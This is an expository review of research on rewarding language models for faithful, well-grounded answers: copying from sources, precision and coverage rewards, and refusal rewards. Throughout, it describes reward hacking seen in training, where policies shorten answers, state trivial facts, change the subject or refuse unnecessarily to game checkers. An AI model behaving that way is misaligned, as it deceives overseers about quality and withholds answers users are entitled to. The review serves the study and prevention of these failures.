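Rewording a source is risky because small changes can alter its meaning. According to one of the passages used by Pham and colleagues, California doesn't tax winnings from its own state lottery but does tax winnings from lotteries elsewhere. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B wrote that "California does not tax lottery winnings", which is false. Copying the sentence would have kept the qualification.

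Copying also makes an answer easier to check, because a reader can search the source for the exact words. Long and colleagues emphasise this benefit for medicine, where patients and even doctors may not know enough about a rare disease to notice a wrong paraphrase.

Coverage and density both measure copying. Coverage is the share of an answer's tokens that belong to copied fragments. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of those fragments, divided by the length of the answer. A ten-word answer has a density of 1 if its words were copied separately and 10 if they were copied as a single run.

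To create training data, the researchers had a model write copied answers in three ways. CP-Order picks out relevant sentences and arranges them. CP-Link does the same and adds short transitions between them. CP-Refine uses one prompt to write an answer and another to criticise it, until the answer copies enough. They also generated ordinary answers, then discarded any candidate that failed tests of faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency. A language-model judge ranked the rest, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the best copied answer. This required only 365 questions, with about five preference pairs for each.

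The main tests use passages that contradict common knowledge, so a model that answers from memory gets the questions wrong. FaithEval covers science. The ConFiQA questions below need several reasoning steps, each of which conflicts with what the model has learned. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | FaithEval, prompted | FaithEval, trained to copy | ConFiQA, prompted | ConFiQA, trained to copy |
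|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1 | 92.8 | 37.3 | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 39.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 92.6 | 15.5 | 83.5 |

CANOE, Si and colleagues' method that trains on synthetic questions, reached 71.4% on FaithEval with Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy also rose from 90.3% to 95.7% on passages that agree with common knowledge. The FaithEval comparison somewhat favours the new method because 241 of its 365 training questions came from that benchmark, although the researchers left them out of the test. ConFiQA provided no training questions, so its results are stronger evidence.

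In these tests the model only picks a letter from a list of options, so it cannot copy. Training on copied answers apparently led it to rely on the passages even when the task requires no quotation. Long and colleagues conclude from the model's internal states that training lowered its confidence in memorised facts and left its handling of the passages mostly unchanged.

Copying helped, but the training also depended on known answers. When a question had a known answer, the researchers added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses. Without this step, accuracy often fell close to the untrained model's. Accuracy also fell, though less, when they kept this step but replaced the copied responses with ordinary ones that had passed the faithfulness filter.

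The trained model copied selectively. Its median coverage was 84%, against 55% for the same model with an ordinary prompt, and its median density was 10.5. CoCoLex, a method that makes a model copy as it generates, had coverage of 99% and density of 50. Its responses contained the correct answer to only 17.9% of the FaithEval questions, about half the share with the ordinary prompt. Long and colleagues call this blind copying.

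The benefit also shrinks when the evidence needs interpretation. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Llama-3-8B improved from 75.5% to 86.9% on questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer. Where the experts had to negotiate, the gain was only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. The passages for these harder questions may contain no sentence that settles the answer. Long and colleagues also warn that their models may repeat a source's mistakes word for word and may perform poorly when the passages are incomplete.

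These results don't contradict the GRPO experiment. Long and colleagues filtered copied answers for relevance and fluency, and used known answers wherever they had them, whereas R rewards a supported sentence whether or not it answers the question. Long and colleagues' work shows that copying can be useful when answers must also meet other requirements, but it doesn't show that a developer can safely maximise R.

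### Tasks that need the exact words

In some tasks, a paraphrase is wrong. Event extraction, for example, turns a text into records of the events it describes. A record for the Harrow Bridge might contain "opened", the word that signals the event, along with "The Harrow Bridge" and "4 May 1931". *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains models for this task with a groundedness reward that checks whether each extracted phrase appears verbatim in the source. "The crossing" would fail this check, even though it fairly describes the bridge.

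A policy could satisfy that check by copying the whole passage into every field. The other rewards discourage this. One penalises phrases longer than the correct ones, another penalises records that nobody asked for, and a third measures how many of the correct events and details the model found. Adjali and colleagues rescale each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that none dominates. These rewards can be computed because every training text comes with a list of the correct events, which open questions don't have.

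Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, point out that one wrong character can do harm in a legal clause or an API key, a string that programs use as a password. Even when copying, language models sometimes substitute a plausible token halfway through a passage or continue past where they should stop. A method that controls copying during generation improved exact reproduction by about 35% in relative terms.

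Under the definition used by Pham and colleagues, a sentence can count as copied and still contain an error. "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic on 4 May 1913" counts because nine of its ten words match the passage, but the year is wrong. A program can catch this error by comparing the strings, which is much easier than judging a paraphrase.

An ordinary faithfulness reward is probably not enough for applications where quotation is preferable, though Pham and colleagues suggest it is. In their own results, plain GRPO produced 14-word answers that left out much of what users had asked for. A developer who wants quotations also has to reward the model for choosing useful ones.

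### What readers need from an answer

The evidence that copying bothers readers is weaker than it first looks. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports people's ratings of answers from four commercial systems. Systems whose citations more often supported their sentences were rated less useful (correlation −0.96). Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5% supported their sentences) but the lowest usefulness rating, 4.34 out of 5, while YouChat had the least accurate (63.6%) and the highest rating, 4.62. Bing Chat's sentences also stayed closest to the cited pages.

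Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both results. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that were accurate and supported by their citations but didn't answer the question.

However, the correlation is based on only four systems, whose ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. People also rated how useful an answer seemed without checking it first. Only 11% of YouChat's statements were fully supported by their citations, so its high rating may partly reflect appealing claims that nobody could verify. The study shows that copied text can be irrelevant, but it doesn't show that readers dislike relevant quotations.

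Pham and colleagues tested the form of the text more directly while choosing instructions for their judge, Gemma. They showed it 404 pairs, each giving the same content as a sentence copied from the passages and in a model's own words. With the instructions they chose, which treat quotation as neither good nor bad, Gemma chose the copied version 47% of the time, close to indifference. A second judge, from Mistral, chose it 63% of the time. Both judges are language models rather than human readers, but their choices give no reason to think that copying by itself makes an answer worse. The experiment's prompt had told the policy to answer "in your own words", so copying there was also a failure to follow instructions, though it would be the right response to a user who asks for a quotation.

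A stronger objection is that an accurate sentence can mislead out of context. Suppose an answer says "The town's railway station is beside the river" and then copies "It was designed by Ada Lindqvist" from the Harrow Bridge passage. The reader will think Lindqvist designed the station. A checker that compares each sentence separately with the passage will probably accept the second one, because it appears there word for word.

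The prompting results of Long and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. For Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, MiniCheck rated the CP-Link answers, which join copied sentences with short transitions, as more faithful than ordinary answers on all three test sets. A language-model judge then compared whole answers for false connections between separate pieces of the source, and CP-Link came last of the five methods for both models on all three sets. CP-Order, which adds no transitions, did much better, so the transitions probably caused the false connections.

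A system can also keep the answer separate from the quotation that supports it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, which gives an answer and quotes a source as evidence. A program checks that the quotation is verbatim, and a reward model trained on human ratings judges whether it supports the answer. The system can decline to answer when the reward model's score is low. Copying more text isn't enough for a high score, because the quotation has to support a particular answer. The reader gets a direct answer and the exact words to check it against, but the reward model can still misjudge whether the quotation supports the answer.

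## Short, empty and off-topic answers: what a precision score leaves out

Most checker rewards measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, but not coverage, the share of the facts a reader needs that the answer gets right. Suppose a complete answer needs 50 facts. An answer that gives only one of them, correctly, has 100% precision and 2% coverage. A precision reward scores it above an answer that attempts all 50 and gets five wrong, which has 90% precision and 90% coverage.

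A precision score rewards shorter answers even if the checker never makes a mistake. Dropping a claim raises expected precision whenever that claim is less likely to be supported than the average of the others, so a policy can increase its reward by cutting its least certain claims until only the safest is left. An all-or-nothing reward, which requires every claim to be supported, strengthens this incentive. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a one-claim answer passes 95% of the time, a ten-claim answer 60% and a 50-claim answer 8%.

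A policy can exploit this in four ways, shown here with the Harrow Bridge question about the opening date and the designer:

- **Saying less:** "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931."
- **Saying what is trivially true:** "The Harrow Bridge was opened and had a designer."
- **Changing the subject:** "The Harrow Bridge cost 2.1 million crowns."
- **Declining:** "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that question."

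The passage fully supports the first three replies, and the refusal makes no claim that could be marked unsupported. Pham and colleagues saw short answers, empty sentences and refusals in their training runs.

### Obvious facts

Trivial claims can make a very weak model look accurate. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, which measures the share of small facts that Wikipedia supports.

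| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

CORE chooses which claims to count before the checker sees them. A person or a language model first lists statements that hold for almost any subject of the same kind, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". Each claim c then gets a weight:

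w(c) = −log P(c | the listed statements)

CORE weights each claim by how surprising it is, so obvious claims have a weight near zero. It then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight, provided that no claim in the set entails another, which removes most repetition.

In another test, the researchers changed about half of the supported facts in some biographies to make them false, then padded the text with obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never on CORE.

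CORE therefore stops trivial and repeated claims from raising the score. An optional relevance check can also give off-topic sentences a weight of zero. But an answer with one informative, true claim still scores 100%, so a policy could gain by saying less. Jiang and colleagues tested CORE only as a measure. If it were used as a reward, a policy might also find safe claims that the weighting model rates as surprising.

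### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw a policy change the subject during training. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. They had also found that rewarding precision alone could make answers much shorter. Their reward therefore has three parts:

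R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those that are supported. W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the base model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, one of the settings they recommend, the opening example comes out differently:

| Answer | F/(T + 1) | Detail term | Total if the judge prefers the base model's answer | Total if the judge prefers this one |
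|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.607 |
| 50 claims, 45 supported | 0.882 | 0.038 | 0.921 | 1.021 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

The long answer now scores higher whatever the judge decides. Nearly all of the change comes from the "+ 1", which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. Its effect shrinks as answers get longer, so 20 supported claims out of 20 still score slightly higher on the first term (0.952) than 48 out of 50 (0.941).

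The formula also scores a refusal no higher than an answer whose claims are all false, unless the judge prefers the refusal. This discourages refusals but, as with exact match, encourages guessing.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning, using its own most accurate answers as examples. They then trained it with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 questions. VeriScore, the claim-checking method described earlier, used Google searches to find supporting evidence. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds.

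The table shows averages over six benchmarks of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the base model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision, % | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
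| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In the main result, the hallucination rate (the share of unsupported claims) of the model trained for precision and relevance fell by 23.1 points, and the model made 23% more supported claims, even though its reward had no term for detail. Precision rose by 19 to 33 points on all six benchmarks. The number of supported claims hardly changed on two benchmarks, but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory, a set of especially hard questions.

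In this comparison, rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims in the answers, but GPT-4o judged them worse because some of the facts had little to do with the question. The "+ 1" may have kept the answers from getting shorter. Adding the detail term raised both precision and detail but made the answers even less relevant, so a developer who tracked only those two numbers would have thought that training was going well.

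The relevance term stops the policy from changing the subject. GPT-4o's verdicts are fairly good evidence of this because a different model acted as judge during training. But the policy can also exploit the judge behind the relevance term, and language-model judges often favour longer answers. The detail term discourages short answers but encourages irrelevant ones, and with λ = 0.1 the judge was no longer enough to prevent this.

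These models answered without retrieval, and Chen and colleagues checked their claims against the web, so the results concern factual correctness. The same formula would work with retrieved passages in place of search results. Changing the subject would probably be easier in RAG, because a policy could get the whole detail bonus by copying supported statements from the passages that are irrelevant to the question. Giving refusals zero would also do more harm in RAG, since a refusal is often the right answer when retrieval fails.

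### One error and the reward is zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use Qwen3-32B to check the whole answer against extracts from web pages. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

They expect this to be harder to exploit than a graded score, which rewards every small change that raises it, including changes of style that the checker happens to rate higher. The binary reward increases only when a change turns a failing answer into a passing one. Padding an answer with true claims raises an average score, but the binary reward stays at zero if the answer still contains an error.

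The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty suggests another advantage. All passing answers get the same multiplier, so the optimum doesn't favour an empty passing answer over a detailed one. Short answers still gain, because more of them pass. If a model splits its output equally between one-claim and ten-claim answers, and each claim has a 95% chance of passing, one-claim answers make up 61% of what is left after removing the failures. That shift is much milder than in the earlier example, where copied answers took over. But a real policy can't remove only the failures, because it often can't predict which answers will fail.

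The results for Qwen3-8B are below, in percentages. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model compares answers, with a correction for length.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

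The binary reward reduced errors the most and hardly changed the AlpacaEval score. The paper describes the VeriScore reward without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary, which makes the comparison with it less decisive. The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the model kept its other skills.

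Answers got shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in false claims.

The model also learned to decline to answer. Told to say "I don't know" when unsure, it did so on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the PopQA questions that it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA the figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. These figures imply that, per 100 questions, it gave about two fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones on PopQA, and about five fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong ones on GPQA. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

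The reward doesn't discourage refusals or short answers, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and the checker's instructions state that omitting information is not an error. Only the KL penalty discourages them. In a test of the penalty's weight, β, a value of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved the content. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so a developer can't assume that a value that worked in one run is safe in another.

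For RAG, the bigger problem is that the checker tests only for contradictions, and an answer can be unfaithful without contradicting the evidence. "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and was the longest in Europe" would pass, because the passage doesn't mention bridge lengths.

### The same idea with documents supplied

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, give a reward of 1 if the reference material supports every claim in an answer and 0 otherwise. They subtract up to 0.2 for a thin answer and 0.2 for bad formatting, and use no KL penalty. In part of the training, the model answers from a long document, which makes this experiment closer to RAG.

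The results below are for the FACTS Grounding benchmark, with a reward based only on the final answer. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share supported.

| Model | Fully supported answers, % | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 35.0 | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 82.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
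| Qwen3-4B, after | 82.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Besides errors, training here removed about half of MiMo's supported claims and about 40% of Qwen's. One cause may be the lack of a KL penalty. Another may be that about 85% of the claims were supported to begin with, so cutting only the unsupported ones couldn't have shortened the answers much. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave both the rewards and these scores, so the gain in the share of supported claims is less certain than the loss of content.

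The penalty for thin answers was too small to prevent this. A bare answer that is sure to pass earns 0.8. A fuller answer avoids the penalty but earns nothing if it contains an error, so it has the higher expected reward only if its chance of being entirely supported is above 80%.

Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. One rewarded answers that a judge rated more informative than the base model's. It hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalised the errors in the base model's longer answers. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the base model. It made answers longer but had the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks. A graded reward, the share of supported claims, performed about as well as the binary one, so withholding partial credit doesn't seem to offer protection by itself.

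### Paying for the facts a question needs

Counting claims treats all facts as equally useful. In a later paper, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two language models list the key points that a good answer to each question should include, some required and some optional. A third model merged the lists. Coverage C is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer, and optional points add up to 0.2 once all the required ones are there. Their preferred reward is

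R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

where G is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and W again records whether a judge prefers the answer to the base model's.

Suppose the Harrow Bridge list has two required points, the year and the designer. Without W, the good paraphrase A scores 0.82, the empty answer D scores 0.50 and the false answer B scores 0.16. D no longer scores as high as A, but it still scores higher than B, which contains an error. The training program also gave extremely short answers a fixed penalty of −0.2, because one model had quickly learned to shorten its answers.

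The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges. The second reward with a grounding term adapts the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, replacing precision with G.

| Reward | Fully supported answers, % | Coverage, % | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44 | 60 | 9.5 |
| Grounding only | 81 | 43 | 4.6 |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 71 | 55 | 8.9 |
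| Grounding and key points | 61 | 72 | 13.8 |
| Grounding, key points and relevance | 58 | 75 | 15.4 |
| Key points only | 25 | 85 | 28.4 |

Rewarding the key points improved coverage far more than the general rewards for detail and relevance did. Rewarding the key points and grounding together improved both coverage and support over the untrained model.

The column for fully supported answers probably makes the long answers look worse than they are, since a single unsupported sentence among 28 is enough to exclude an answer. If errors were independent, these figures would mean that about 92% of the untrained model's claims were supported, rising to between 95% and 97% after training with any of the five rewards. This is a rough estimate because errors tend to cluster, but Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less than the other measures. A reader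 who checks every claim may prefer 15 claims with an occasional error to four supported ones, while a doctor who acts on the answer may prefer the four.

Adding the terms together also creates a loophole. The first unsupported sentence reduces G to zero, so further errors don't lower the reward. A policy that is likely to make one mistake anyway could therefore guess at every remaining key point. The experiment doesn't show whether any policy learned to do this.

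Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, began with the opposite problem. Rewards for covering a checklist produce long answers with more false and unnecessary content, as Mahmoud and colleagues had found. Their method, FORK, counts a sentence towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary. Each checklist item has one credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth of a credit each. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the grader. The reward is then

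R = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

where β sets the weight of coverage and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. With β = 1, the single safe fact from the opening example scores 0.04 and the answer with 45 correct facts scores 0.90. A plain average would give the single fact 0.51. In training, too, a plain average led to lower coverage than this formula did, 26.2% against 32.5%, because higher precision could make up for missing content.

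Training Qwen2.5-7B on the checklist alone raised its coverage on medical questions from 22.6% to 35.7%, but its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters or tokens (the paper gives no unit), and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. Training with FORK and β = 1 raised coverage to 32.5%, with an answer length of 3,533 and a win rate of 68.0%.

FORK therefore penalises every exploit except a claim that the grader wrongly accepts. It even penalises refusals, because they cover nothing on the checklist. But this means an honest refusal scores zero even when the passages lack the answer, and a useful warning missing from the checklist counts as unnecessary. The grader's decisions about what is necessary also correlated only moderately (0.53) with those of stronger models. FORK checks facts without retrieved passages, so a version for faithfulness would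 instead have to check whether the passages support each claim. Nobody has reported a run with such a version.

Checklists can also save computation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines checklist precision and coverage with a truthfulness score. Its reward took 57 seconds to compute without parallel processing, compared with 235 seconds for VeriScore, because it needs no web searches during training. Preparing the checklists and reward models took 20 hours.

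### Making refusals earn their reward

A coverage reward discourages every refusal, including the right ones. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for refusing an unanswerable question and for explaining correctly what information is missing. For the shortened Harrow Bridge passage, "The passage gives the opening date but doesn't name the designer" would earn more than "I can't answer that." The paper's 3-billion-parameter model became better at both refusing and explaining, and kept most of its performance on answerable questions. This method requires training questions for which the missing information is known. A model could also learn to claim that information is missing when it isn't, so the training has to include answerable questions on which refusing earns nothing.

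Refusal rewards based on a model's past success don't need such labels. Zhang and colleagues trained search agents with these rewards and warn that the method could lead to more refusals on subjects the model knows poorly, such as minority cultures and topics in less common languages. Each refusal might be justified on its own, but people who ask about those subjects would get fewer answers, even when a search had found the evidence.
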